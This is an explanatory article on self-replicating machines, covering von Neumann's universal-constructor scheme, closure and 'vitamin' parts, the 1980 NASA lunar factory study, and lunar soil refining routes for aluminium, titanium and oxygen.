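# Self-replicating machines: how close they are, and whether human colonies in space will come first

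## What a self-replicating machine is

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, builds complete working copies of itself from raw materials. A group of machines also counts if together they can build another of every machine in the group. Plants and bacteria copy themselves, but nobody has yet built a machine that does.

Much of the interest in replicators comes from their possible use in space. Launching heavy equipment from Earth is expensive, but in principle only one replicator would have to be sent. It would build a copy of itself from local rock, the two would build two more, and the number would keep doubling while materials and energy lasted. Such machines might reach the Moon or Mars before or after a human settlement there can survive without shipments from Earth. Which is more likely depends on how far engineers are from building a replicator, which in turn depends on what counts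 as one.

*Self-Reproducing Machines*, the first chapter of a book on the idea's early history, traces self-replicating machines to the late 1600s, when opponents of René Descartes's view that animals are machines cited machine reproduction as an obvious absurdity. The mathematician John von Neumann developed a theory of such machines in 1948. In 1956, the mathematician Edward F. Moore proposed "artificial living plants", solar-powered seashore factories that would copy themselves from air, water and soil, and that people would harvest for their components. In a 1970 lecture, the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined replicators on Saturn's moon Enceladus that would send ice to Mars, others that would cover deserts with solar-powered factories, and a kit that a poor country could use to grow an industry.

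### Software, modules and raw materials

People use "self-replicating" for three different achievements. One is software that copies itself. Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first experiments of this sort in 1953, on a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. *From Idea to Reality*, a later chapter of the same history, describes how he filled a strip of memory with numbers that could copy themselves into other squares if the right "helper" number was nearby, and how groups of cooperating numbers emerged and evolved. Computer viruses also copy themselves. All such programs need only memory and processor time, which people have already supplied.

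Jackrit Suthakorn and Gregory Chirikjian of Johns Hopkins University worked on robots that put together ready-made modules. Their definition of self-replication, as Freitas and Merkle report in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), requires only that a robot assemble an exact copy of itself from passive components.

The definition in *Self-Reproducing Machines* requires a full replicator to collect and process its own raw materials, which neither programs nor robots that assemble modules do.

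*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that small devices that assemble themselves from a few simple parts have proved remarkably easy to build, while large-scale replicators demand great effort. Von Neumann anticipated the reason in 1949, when he warned that anyone who makes the starting parts too large and too capable will "lose the problem at the moment of defining it". For example, a robot that snaps together four modules, each with its own motor and circuits, leaves nearly all the manufacturing to whoever made the modules.

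A self-replicating machine needs a suitable environment to copy itself, so a claim to have built one means little unless we know its feedstock, the material it uses to make the copy. Feedstock can be raw rock, refined metal or finished parts.

### Von Neumann's scheme

In a 1948 lecture, *The general and logical theory of automata*, von Neumann showed how a machine could build another as complicated as itself, or more so. Organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods evolution has produced more complicated ones. It is harder to see how a machine could do this, because it must contain a full description of what it builds, along with the equipment to act on that description. That seems to make the parent more complicated than its offspring, so each generation would be simpler than the last.

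The method came from Alan Turing, who had described a single computing machine that could imitate any other computing machine after reading a description of it. Von Neumann wanted the equivalent for construction, and combined three devices:

- A is a constructor. It reads a coded description of any machine and builds that machine out of parts. This is the universal constructor.
- B is a copier. It takes a description and makes a second, identical one.
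- C is a controller. It switches A and B on in turn, puts the new description into the new machine and sets that machine loose.

Call the three together D, and call the description of D, in the code that A reads, I(D). The complete replicator is D with I(D) inserted into it. First, C has A read I(D) and build a second D. Next, C has B copy I(D). Finally, C inserts the copy into the new D and releases it. In symbols:

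D + I(D) → D + I(D) + D → D + I(D) + D + I(D)

The last line contains two complete replicators. In lectures the following year, von Neumann put the copying step before the building step, which doesn't change the outcome.

Von Neumann's scheme depends on using the description in two separate ways. The machine follows it as instructions for building D, and B copies its marks to make the offspring's tape without interpreting them, much as a photocopier can duplicate a manual in any language. The description therefore needs to cover only D. If it also had to specify the description that the offspring carries, it would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on without end, and no finite tape could hold it. The argument is not circular, because A, B and C work with any description, so a designer can specify all three completely before writing I(D).

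Von Neumann considered having the machine inspect itself and copy what it finds, but he thought this would be harder than working from a tape. A machine's parts connect in all directions, so it is difficult to keep track of which ones have already been checked, whereas a copier can run along a tape from one end to the other.

If the description covers D plus some other machine F, the replicator builds F as well as a copy of itself. F makes the replicator useful, and could be a solar panel or a section of a habitat. A random change in the F part of the description gives offspring that still reproduce but make a different product, and they pass the change on. Von Neumann compared this to a mutation.

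A real machine may not need all of this. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) points to far simpler replicators, such as Langton's loops, small patterns that copy themselves on a computer grid with no obvious need for a universal constructor. A replicator only has to be able to build its own parts. The separation of description from machinery seems harder to do without. According to a theoretical result in *Tests of constructor theory* (2026), accurate self-reproduction requires this separation unless the laws of physics already contain the organism's design. The two findings are compatible, since a machine can carry a separate description and still build only a narrow range of things. Engineers tend to want more versatile machines anyway. Ellery, in *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value*, treats the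 universal constructor as a general-purpose automated factory that could copy itself if programmed to.

Living cells work the same way. DNA holds the description. The ribosome, a molecular machine that builds proteins from instructions transcribed from DNA, does much of the constructor's work, and separate enzymes copy the DNA letter by letter before the cell divides. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene in 1948, five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA. The biologist Sydney Brenner said in an interview for Web of Stories that von Neumann had been right and the physicist Erwin Schrödinger wrong, because Schrödinger had thought of the chromosome as both the plan and the builder. Von Neumann himself noted that the parallel is limited, because a gene probably contains only general cues for what it helps to produce, while I(D) has to specify the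 whole machine.

### What the proof leaves out

In von Neumann's first model of a self-replicating machine, described in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969), the machine floats on an endless lake among loose switches, delay units, girders, sensors, cutters, welders and artificial muscles. The constructor identifies each part that bumps into it and welds the useful ones into place. The tape is a zigzag chain of girders, in which a protruding girder stands for a one and a bare joint for a zero.

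This picture was awkward to work with. Burks, who edited von Neumann's unfinished manuscripts, judged that the moving parts were too unlike real mechanics and chemistry to be interesting in themselves and added nothing to the logic. Following a suggestion from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, von Neumann switched to a cellular automaton, an unlimited grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. Each square updates at every tick of a clock according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. A machine is a pattern on the grid, and it builds by sending pulses that change blank squares into working ones.

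Von Neumann could make every rule on the grid exact, which let him prove that a finite machine obeying fixed, simple rules can build a complete copy of itself, including its description, without contradiction. The design needed roughly 200,000 squares, far beyond the computers of the time, and no one implemented it until 1995, in a somewhat simplified form. That version has a body of 6,329 squares and a tape of 145,315, and takes about 63 billion steps to make one copy.

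The proof leaves out much of what building hardware would require. The machine never has to gather material, since a blank square becomes a component as soon as the right pulses arrive. It doesn't have to find energy either; even in the lake version, as *Dalek* (2026) notes, the environment provides energy and motion. Parts never wear out, and *From Idea to Reality* observes that the design has no means of self-maintenance, so almost any outside damage would threaten it. *Tests of constructor theory* adds that the model leaves open whether self-reproduction can arise under actual physical laws without adaptations engineered beforehand. Living cells show that physics permits self-reproduction, but not that people can engineer it in metal and silicon.

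At the 1948 meeting, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch asked von Neumann about machines that could replace their own damaged parts. Von Neumann saw no obstacle in principle, but remarked that injured tissue tends to restore itself and industrial materials mostly do not. He had a better answer for errors in calculation, which was to run three machines side by side and go with the majority after every step. If each machine errs once in 10 billion operations, one machine working alone will make about 100 errors in a job of a trillion operations. With three, the chance of even one failed vote in the whole job is about 1 in 33 million. Majority voting can't repair a worn bearing, though, so something still has to make a new one and fit it.

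### From rock to finished copy

With materials, energy and wear put back in, replication becomes a physical cycle of five steps:

1. Dig. The machine collects raw material. On the Moon, Mars or an asteroid this means regolith, the loose dust and broken rock that covers the surface.
2. Refine. It separates that material into metals, glass and whatever else it needs.
3. Make parts. It shapes the refined materials into gears, wires, motors and computer chips.
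4. Assemble. It puts the parts together into a new machine.
5. Control and repair. It directs all the other work, notices faults and replaces what wears out.

Each of the first three steps produces the feedstock for the next, while control and repair go on throughout. Every step also takes power, so the machine has to build its own power supply. Von Neumann's scheme covers assembly and the information side of control. It starts with a lake of ready-made parts, so it leaves out digging, refining and making parts, which are most of the engineering. A system's closure, the share of itself that it can make, depends largely on those early steps.

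### Why "compact" matters

World industry as a whole is already a self-replicating machine in one sense, since it makes more of itself, with people doing much of the work. *The AI Industrial Explosion* traces some of the links: steelmaking uses ore, coal and electricity, machinery uses steel, electronics and plastics, and a new factory uses concrete, steel and machinery. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that this system is held back because nobody can manufacture workers. Binder calculates that if AI and robots did all the work, an economy using American production methods of 2017 could double its output about once a year.

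Such an economy would be a replicator, but it would be too large to launch on a rocket. No part of today's industry that is small enough to ship can reproduce itself. A steelworks, for example, does not make the chips in its control room. The interesting case for space is a compact replicator, one small enough to travel as cargo. The seed is the first set of machines to arrive at a site, from which everything else grows.

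How small a replicator could be is an open question, and estimates differ widely. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the entire economy as the smallest technological system able to reproduce itself. A commenter objected that an economy without pianos would reproduce itself just as well. That seems right, and the same goes for many other products, but it does not show how much could be removed before the economy could no longer reproduce itself. Another commenter compared the million people that SpaceX considers necessary for a space colony with the machine the essay proposes, a box one metre on a side.

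The box, which the author calls an Autofac, is a machine shop scaled down from about 6,250 kilograms to 50, with robot arms and AI in place of the machinist. It would take in a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and produce a second box in about a month. The author reasons that a machinist with steel and enough time can make any part of a machine shop. Commenters asked about the drill bits, which need a tolerance of a ten-thousandth of an inch, and about the chips. On precision, the author replied that machinists have known since the early 1800s how to make more accurate tools from less accurate ones. The chips, castings and electricity would come from outside, and a remote data centre would run most of the software. The Autofac would therefore still depend on the world economy for mining, refining and the hardest parts to make.

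## How much of itself the machine must be able to make

The proposed Autofac would need another package of castings and electronics for every copy it made. Engineers describe this dependence in terms of closure. According to Freitas and Merkle, a system has closure if its output equals or exceeds everything it consists of. Without closure, the system can keep copying itself only if supplies keep arriving from outside.

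### Matter, energy and information

A replicator needs closure of matter, energy and information. Matter closure means it can process materials in every way its own construction requires. Energy closure means it can generate enough energy in the right forms, such as heat for a furnace and electricity for a robot. Information closure means it can control all the work itself. A lunar factory whose robots were steered by people on Earth could have closure of matter and energy but not of information.

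A machine with full closure still takes in rock and sunlight from its surroundings, but it gathers them itself. Engineers often call the parts a machine can't make "vitamins", because people can't make vitamin C and have to get it from food.

Freitas and Merkle take American industry as proof that full closure of matter and energy is possible, and computer viruses as proof that full closure of information is possible. Nobody has yet combined all three in a compact machine.

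Freitas and Merkle also mention Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which took in ore, coal and rubber, made its own steel, glass, tyres and engines, and came close to full closure for car parts. Closure is harder for a replicator, because it would have to make the steelworks and the glassworks as well as the cars.

### Why one machine has several closure figures

Most published figures give closure as a share of mass. Early studies of space manufacturing, which Freitas and Merkle cite, estimated that 90 to 96 per cent was attainable, though for factories that made other products rather than copies of themselves. The remainder would be parts like microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. *Feasibility*, the engineering section of a NASA study from 1980, expresses the same idea as a "Tukey ratio", which is the mass of outside supplies divided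 by the mass of everything that goes into a copy, so a replicator with no imports has a ratio of zero.

Closure can be much lower when measured by part types or processes than by mass. Suppose a 1,000-kilogram machine makes all of its parts except 20 kilograms of imported chips, bearings and sensors. Its closure by mass is 98 per cent. If the imports account for 120 of its 400 part types, its closure by part type is 70 per cent. If making every part would take 60 processes, 35 of them needed only for the imported parts, its closure by process is 42 per cent. These numbers are invented, but chips alone could produce a gap of that size. Ellery, in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, counts around 30 complex physical and chemical processes in a modern chip foundry.

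Mass is the right measure of closure for estimating launch costs, since at 96 per cent closure a shipment weighs a twenty-fifth of what it otherwise would, but it's a poor measure of how much engineering remains. Friedman, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, points out that it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of microchips. A designer who wants to make the chips on site has to add that equipment to the system, and then find a way to make the equipment on site too.

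The last few per cent are also hard because designers import whatever is most difficult to make, which leaves the worst problems until last. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) therefore recommends against aiming for full closure at the start, and calls nearly full closure "vastly easier".

### How the parts list grows

A member of NASA's Advisory Council once asked why nobody simply programmed a lathe to make another lathe. W. E. Bradley replied that a lathe can't do this alone because it also needs a motor to drive it, a grinder to sharpen its tools and a way to make cutting bits. Freitas and Gilbreath published Bradley's note in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the full report of the 1980 study.

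Bradley visited a company in Muncy, Pennsylvania, that had a machine shop, a foundry, a woodworking shop and a toolroom. The whole complex, except perhaps the foundry, seemed able to duplicate itself with human help. Bradley suggested replacing the workers with mobile manipulators called "factons". The shop could make most of a facton, but not its computer chips and memory, and the shop would still need steel stock, abrasives and a source of power.

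Filling such a gap creates new ones, because making the missing part requires a new process and a machine to carry it out, and the factory can't make some of that machine's parts either. The NASA team proposed working through the gaps systematically, repeatedly checking each component against what the factory could produce and adding machines where needed. On each pass, the designer asks whether the factory can make every part, in large enough quantities and fast enough.

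According to *Feasibility*, this loop ends with a design of finite size if making each part requires, on average, less than one new part, and never ends if it requires more than one. If that average is r, a design that starts with 1,000 parts needs 1,000r new parts to make them, 1,000r² more to make those, and so on. For r below one, the total is 1,000/(1 − r), which is 2,000 parts if r is 0.5 and 10,000 if r is 0.9. A small change in how self-contained the technology is can therefore greatly change the size of the factory.

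In practice r would fall as the list grew, because a new machine often uses screws and motors that are already on the list. Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro of NASA argued that the list must eventually end, and *Feasibility* repeats their reasoning. All existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of parts, and many operations can make more than one kind, so a finite set of machines can make them all. This is correct, but that set could still be as large as world industry.

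### Simpler parts and slower work

Ellery writes that a machine can reach closure only by minimising the number of different materials, parts and manufacturing processes it needs. For example, the motors in Ellery's lunar design use coils of wire instead of permanent magnets, because the best permanent magnets contain rare-earth elements that would be hard to get from lunar soil.

Bradley applied the same thinking to machine tools and imagined a single machine that could turn, mill and drill. It would be a lathe with a wider table, a standard vise and a headstock able to hold either the workpiece or the cutter. If this "one-machine shop" had few enough types of part, it might be able to copy itself, given power, steel and someone or something to operate it.

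Looser tolerances also help, because a part that still works when it is a tenth of a millimetre out can be made by a less accurate machine, which is itself easier to make. In the NASA team's lunar factory, moulding machines would cast parts to loose tolerances, and lasers would then finish only the complex parts and those that must be precise.

Slower operation also reduces the equipment needed, since one lathe can do in ten months the work ten lathes do in one month. If a factory can make every part but not quickly enough, the NASA procedure allows the designer either to change the machines or to accept a longer replication time.

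The machine cannot be too slow or inefficient. Ellery's *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2025) defines "vertical closure" by the ratio of physical output to input, or the resources returned on those invested. A factory could make all its own parts and still return less than it uses. If a solar panel took five years' worth of its own output to make and wore out after four, a factory that ran on such panels would lose energy with each one it built. A sound design has to produce enough surplus for repairs and for the next copy.

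### The lunar factory of 1980

The NASA study ran for ten weeks in the summer of 1980 at the University of Santa Clara in California. Its replication team, led by Richard Laing, considered two factories for the Moon. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro proposed one that would build complete copies of itself nearby. Its solar cells would cover tens of square kilometres and produce tens of gigawatts, making it far too large to be a compact replicator.

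The other design, which Freitas and Zachary (1981) also presented at a conference in Princeton, would grow from a seed of 100 tonnes. After landing, the seed would unfold into a disc 120 metres across. Robots would strip-mine a ring-shaped pit around it, carry the soil to the factory and tip the waste back along the pit's inner edge, making new ground for the disc to spread onto. The factory could also build separate seeds and send them elsewhere. It had eight subsystems:

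| Subsystem | Job | Estimated mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder network | Lets mobile robots find their position | 1,000 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into basalt slabs for the floor | 12,000 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul and level soil | 4,400 |
| Chemical processing | Extracts elements and makes reagents | 15,300–76,400 |
| Fabrication | Casts and machines parts | 137–20,000 |
| Assembly, transport and repair | Stores parts, builds machines and fixes them | 6,100–7,200 |
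| Central computer | Directs the work | 2,200 |
| Solar canopy | Supplies power from a roof of solar cells | 22,000 |
| Total | | 63,100–145,600 |

The estimated power requirement was 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, nominally 1.7, mostly for chemical processing. The team had ruled out a nuclear plant for the larger of its two designs because it would be too heavy and too difficult to copy. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, is more optimistic and suggests that a replicator could build a reactor like the early British Magnox type from lunar materials.

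The team chose the figure of 100 tonnes, then checked it by estimating the masses of the subsystems, whose total was consistent with it. *Feasibility* gives several reasons for the choice. Four Apollo missions could have delivered roughly that mass. It lay between the 433-tonne seed that Freitas had proposed for an interstellar probe and estimates of 15 to 107 tonnes for lunar factories that would only partly replicate. NASA's former administrator, Robert Frosch, had also used the figure in public. Freitas and Zachary call the design a proof of principle and its numbers "only crude estimates".

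The one-year replication time was also a trial value. The team checked it by estimating the equipment needed to make 100 tonnes of factory per working year. The team's growth table counts two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar night. Paving and unpacking would take another working year before work on the first copy could begin.

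#### How the team estimated closure

The numerical closure estimate covers only chemical elements. It starts from an extraction ratio, the mass of soil that the factory must process to obtain enough of an element for one kilogram of machine:

R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the finished machine, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction the process recovers, which the team set at 0.93 for every element. The lunar soil they assumed is 13.2 per cent iron, so a machine that is half iron needs about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million of the same soil, so a machine that is 1 per cent copper needs about 750 kilograms.

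The team assumed that the factory would extract one element after another from the same soil, so the scarcest element determines how much soil it must process. If the factory in this example processed only 10 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine, it would have all the iron it needed but only about 1 per cent of the copper. If every other element were common, its closure would be about 99 per cent. To make the last 1 per cent, it would have to dig 75 times as much soil.

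The team ran the calculation for three lists of elements:

| Elements in the machine | Basis of the list | Soil needed for full closure (kg per kg of machine) |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | US industrial consumption, 1972–1976 | 2,984 |
| 28 | Average non-fuel materials that people used, 1968 | 1,631 |
| 18 | The team's own list for the lunar factory | 45 |

A 100-tonne copy built from 18 elements would therefore take about 4,500 tonnes of soil, and one built from 84 would take about 300,000 tonnes. For all three lists of elements, closure passed 90 per cent at between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. Freitas and Zachary concluded that it might be more economical to settle for 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest.

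An appendix to the study, *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, explains how the team arrived at the list of 18. They listed the factory's basic materials, then the chemicals needed to produce them, then the chemicals needed to produce those, until nothing seemed to be missing. They ended with 18 elements, 12 minerals and 11 other chemicals. Copper isn't on the list, so the wiring would have to use another metal, such as aluminium. The appendix estimates that a factory able to extract all 84 elements would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself.

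This is good evidence that a short list of materials makes replication much easier, but it doesn't show that the lunar factory would have worked. The 18 elements include boron, which the electronics would need, and the team couldn't specify how to extract it without knowing more about where it occurs on the Moon. They also didn't account for every robot and structure element by element, which the appendix says a rigorous proof would require.

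A machine that has the right elements may still be unable to make the parts. The estimated mass of the fabrication equipment ranges from 137 kilograms to 20 tonnes, which is too wide a range to show much about what making every part would take. The table in *Feasibility* also lists 3,000 kilograms for electronics production in parentheses, and the subsystem masses add up to the lower total only without that figure.

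#### What the team assumed about automation

The team designed the factory to run with no people, partly because this was the hardest case. They required only that the technology be conceivable after two decades of dedicated research. According to an appendix in Freitas and Gilbreath, the necessary machine intelligence was beyond the state of the art in 1980, but people expected it within two or three decades.

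Freitas and Zachary supported this expectation with examples from industry at the time. At Ingersoll-Rand, a computer ran six machine tools that could make about 500 different parts, with three operators and a supervisor on each shift. Fujitsu FANUC in Japan planned a plant where robots would build robots, with 100 people supervising. These examples were reasonable grounds for expecting machines to shape metal with few people around, but weaker grounds for expecting a factory to mine, refine, build and repair everything by itself.

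The computing requirements have turned out to be easy to meet. The team estimated that the factory's description would take about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a phone. They also allowed for less ambitious versions, in which people would control the robots or supervise the computer from Earth, or live in the factory and help it reproduce.

### Why a smaller factory is harder

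*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) uses the term "seed mass" for the mass of the smallest factory that can produce everything it needs for growth. A 10-tonne seed would be much cheaper to send than the 100-tonne one in the NASA design, but many industrial processes don't scale down in proportion. A furnace half as wide, long and tall holds an eighth as much material but has a quarter of the surface, so it loses twice as much heat per kilogram of material.

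The 100-tonne seed was already close to such limits. Its two plants for dissolving minerals in acid weighed 1,250 kilograms each and together made up 2.5 per cent of the seed. The lunar-resources researcher David Criswell had told the team that the smallest practical size was about 1,000 kilograms. In a 10-tonne seed, one plant of that size would take up 10 per cent of the mass, not counting any other process that has a minimum size.

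A small system also leaves specialised machines idle. Freitas and Merkle consider a chip-making machine that weighs several tons, contains a few ounces of chips and makes a chip a minute. By their figures, it would take 24 days to produce its own weight in chips, but only about a minute to produce the few ounces needed for a copy of itself. A large economy can keep such a machine busy by selling the surplus chips, while a lone replicator has to carry and copy the whole machine even though it has very little work for it.

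The essay *Heterogenous v. homogenous manufacturing* generalises this to argue that present-day technology can't support an independent colony on Mars. A colony's equipment might contain ten thousand to a million kinds of part, which on Earth come from a thousand or more specialised factories. Each factory pays for itself by supplying a region or the whole world, while a colony might need less than one of a given part per year. A colony would also need fewer chips, but nobody knows how to build a proportionally smaller plant for the most advanced ones. The essay adds that a part carries traces of the process that made it, so another process may not produce a true substitute. The Space Review's *Diversifying our planetary portfolio* also argues that settlers would have to fit a globally spread industry into a small package, but leaves open whether they could.

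These arguments are strong against copying today's factories at a smaller scale, but weaker against a machine whose designers choose its parts to suit its tools. A replicator doesn't have to compete on price or make the best version of anything. It can use a heavy cast frame where a commercial product would use a light alloy, and make its parts one at a time on a general-purpose machine. The essay accepts that a computer-controlled machine shop could supply many of a colony's spare parts. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) goes further and proposes replicators that would be 95 to 99 per cent local material by mass, with helper machines based on processes from the 18th and 19th centuries.

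How far this trade can shrink a replicator is unknown. *Realization*, another section of the NASA study, says that nobody knew the minimum size of a fully autonomous system, and that the designs up to then had been "quite large". Control is particularly difficult, because a replicator that uses the methods of 19th-century workshops needs computers and sensors to replace their skilled workers. Ellery rules out a chip foundry as far too expensive for a self-replicating system, and accepts that this also rules out making modern computers and high-efficiency solar cells. Such a machine would have to either run itself with much cruder electronics or keep importing chips.

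## Turning rock into usable materials

A replicator on the Moon would start with regolith, which lies 3 to 5 metres deep on the maria, the dark plains of old lava, and 5 to 15 metres deep in the highlands. Meteorite impacts have already ground most of it to powder, so a lunar mine could skip much of the crushing needed on Earth. Extracting the metal is harder, because nearly all of it is bound to oxygen, which the replicator has to remove before it can use the metal.

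### What the Moon has and what it lacks

Ellery (2020), in *Sustainable in-situ resource utilization on the moon*, gives the make-up of lunar soil by mass:

| Element | Share of the soil |
|---|---|
| Oxygen | 45% |
| Silicon | 21% |
| Iron | 6–15% |
| Aluminium | 5–13% |
| Calcium | 8–10% |
| Titanium | 6% |
| Magnesium | 5% |
| Carbon | 124 parts per million |
| Nitrogen | 81 parts per million |
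| Hydrogen | 46 parts per million |
| Chlorine | 30 parts per million |

The highlands have the most aluminium, and the maria have the most iron and titanium. Few places would have as much titanium as the 6 per cent in the table. Titanium comes mainly from ilmenite, an iron-titanium oxide that is about a third titanium, so the soil would have to be nearly a fifth ilmenite, which is the top of Ellery's range for the maria.

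A cubic metre of soil holds only about 206 grams of carbon, 135 grams of nitrogen and 50 grams of chlorine. Ellery treats copper as unavailable.

Ellery then lists the materials that a simple factory needs, and finds a source for each:

| Job | Material | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | Iron, aluminium | Ilmenite; anorthite, the main highland mineral |
| Wiring | Aluminium | Anorthite |
| Heat insulation, lenses | Silica fibre and glass | Anorthite |
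| Furnace linings | Alumina (aluminium oxide) | Anorthite |
| Flexible insulation, lubricating oil | Silicone | Silicon, scarce carbon, and chlorine from Earth |
| Magnets and motor cores | Iron alloys with silicon, nickel or cobalt | Lunar minerals and meteorites |
| Tool tips, heating filaments | Tungsten | Meteorites |
| Light sensors | Selenium | Meteorites |

Silicone is on the list because it uses less carbon than ordinary plastics. Polyethylene is about 86 per cent carbon by mass, while the simplest silicone is about a third carbon, because its backbone is made of silicon and oxygen. Ellery concludes in *Lunar Demandite* that lunar resources could supply every kind of material in a spacecraft, "with certain provisos".

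### From rock to aluminium

Aluminium shows what refining involves. Ellery's route starts with anorthite, a compound of calcium, aluminium, silicon and oxygen, and has four steps:

1. Sort. Magnetic separation concentrates the anorthite.
2. Dissolve. Hot hydrochloric acid turns the calcium and aluminium into chlorides and leaves solid silica behind:

   CaAl₂Si₂O₈ + 8HCl → CaCl₂ + 2AlCl₃ + 2SiO₂ + 4H₂O

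3. Bake. The aluminium chloride crystallises with water. Heating it to 100 °C drives off the acid and leaves aluminium hydroxide, which turns into alumina at 400 °C.
4. Remove the oxygen. A solid piece of alumina serves as the negative electrode in a bath of molten calcium chloride at 900 to 1,100 °C. An electric current pulls the oxygen out of the alumina and through the salt to a positive electrode made of graphite, and aluminium remains.

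The last step is the FFC (Fray-Farthing-Chen) process, which works on many oxides, so one type of equipment could produce iron, titanium, silicon and aluminium. Titanium comes out as a solid that a machine can crush into powder for a 3D printer.

The route consumes very little of its reagents if the plant recovers them, but it needs large amounts of them in circulation. By the equation, each kilogram of aluminium requires about 5.4 kilograms of hydrogen chloride. The baking step recovers three quarters of this. The rest ends up in the calcium chloride, which can top up the salt bath or react with steam above 425 °C to release hydrogen chloride. If 1 per cent of the chlorine escaped, replacing it locally would mean extracting all the chlorine from a cubic metre of soil for every kilogram of aluminium.

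The graphite electrode wears away because the oxygen that reaches it combines with the carbon to form carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide. Making each kilogram of aluminium would consume at least a third of a kilogram of graphite, or the carbon in about 1.6 cubic metres of soil. Ellery proposes converting all the gas to carbon dioxide, then reacting it with hydrogen over a nickel catalyst at 300 °C to make methane and water. Heating the methane to 1,400 °C splits it into carbon and hydrogen, and electrolysis of the water recovers the remaining hydrogen and releases the oxygen. The plant must then form the carbon into a new electrode.

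Molten regolith electrolysis needs neither the acid nor the salt. A reactor melts the soil at 1,300 to 1,700 °C and passes a current through it. Oxygen bubbles off at the positive electrode, and metal collects at the negative one. According to Ellery, the metal comes out as "mongrel alloys" whose properties depend on the soil used. These may be good enough for paving slabs or crude beams, but not for motor cores or wire. A self-replicating factory needs predictable materials, so it would still have to purify the metal.

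### Using one process's waste in another

In what Ellery calls a lunar industrial ecology, the by-products of each process are raw materials for others. The aluminium route also yields silica for glass and insulation, and some of its alumina can line furnaces or serve as a catalyst. Hydrogen at about 1,000 °C converts ilmenite into iron, titanium dioxide and water. The salt bath then turns the titanium dioxide into titanium, and electrolysis recovers the hydrogen from the water.

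The hydrochloric acid is made from ordinary salt brought from Earth. The factory makes nitric acid from nitrogen in the lunar soil, then reacts it with the salt to produce hydrochloric acid and sodium nitrate. Potassium chloride, a by-product of processing another lunar mineral, turns the sodium nitrate back into salt, leaving the nitrogen in potassium nitrate. Ellery would use some of this as a catalyst, but accepts that the shortage of nitrogen limits how much acid the factory can make. Making one kilogram of hydrogen chloride ties up the nitrogen from nearly 3 cubic metres of soil.

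Because the acid is recycled, a single factory would need this nitrogen only for its first supply and to make up for leaks. In a replicator, however, every copy needs its own first supply. A plant that dissolved enough rock for 10 kilograms of aluminium at a time would hold about 54 kilograms of hydrogen chloride, which takes about 87 kilograms of salt to make. Each copy would have to import the salt, a small amount next to a 20-tonne machine, or extract the chlorine from more than 1,000 cubic metres of soil.

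#### Why the design needs asteroids

Common lunar minerals can't supply enough nickel, cobalt, tungsten or selenium, so Ellery proposes getting them from the remains of asteroids that hit the Moon. Iron meteorites contain nickel and cobalt as metal, so there is no oxygen to remove. At 55 °C and ordinary pressure, carbon monoxide combines with nickel to form a gas, nickel carbonyl, which breaks down at higher temperatures and leaves pure nickel. Iron and cobalt form similar gases at higher pressures, so the factory could separate all three metals and reuse the carbon monoxide.

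Ellery writes that adding asteroid material to the Moon's own allows full closure of matter, and suggests landing whole asteroids there. The chemistry of meteorites supports this better for nickel than for tungsten. Meteorite metal contains 0.1 to 5 grams of tungsten per tonne, so a kilogram of tungsten would require 200 to 10,000 tonnes of metal. A factory would need tungsten only for small parts such as tool tips and filaments, but even a few hundred grams would require it to process far more than its own weight in meteorites.

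Whether machines could find the meteorites is also uncertain. Ellery (2018), in *The Machine to End All Machines*, puts the average meteorite content of lunar soil at only 1 per cent and proposes drilling for buried deposits. Readings from orbit show magnetic anomalies on the northern rim of the South Pole–Aitken basin, a huge crater on the Moon's far side. These may mark the remains of an iron asteroid about 100 kilometres across, but the readings can't show whether a machine could dig the metal out.

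### What has worked so far

Part of the aluminium route has worked in a laboratory. *Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon* (Ellery, 2025) reports turning imitation lunar soil (simulant) into aluminium wire for 3D printing. The team sorted the simulant magnetically, leached it twice with hydrochloric acid and processed the resulting alumina in molten salt at 900 °C. The British company Metalysis had earlier used the FFC process to turn titanium dioxide into titanium. Ellery puts the purity of the metal it produces at over 99 per cent.

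Most of the other reactions in the ecology are familiar from chemical plants on Earth, but the combined system still exists only as a flowchart. That includes the loops meant to return nearly all the chlorine, nitrogen and carbon, which are the most important part for a replicator. A demonstration that makes a length of wire doesn't test these loops.

In late 2024, NASA and the Houston company Lunar Resources tested molten regolith electrolysis at a larger scale, running a reactor called LR-1 for nine hours in a vacuum chamber (*Large-Scale Demonstration of Molten Regolith Electrolysis for Oxygen Production*). The team took two days to heat 25 kilograms of simulated lunar soil to about 1,400 °C, then applied 210 amps at 45 volts, which heated the melt to over 1,700 °C (Tomaswick, 2026, *Zapping Moon Dirt With Electricity Could Keep Future Astronauts Breathing*). The reactor produced 575 grams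 of oxygen, or 2.3 per cent of the simulant's starting weight, in gas that was around 80 per cent oxygen. Oxygen makes up over 40 per cent of lunar soil, so roughly 95 per cent of the oxygen stayed in the melt. The metal collected at the bottom as slag.

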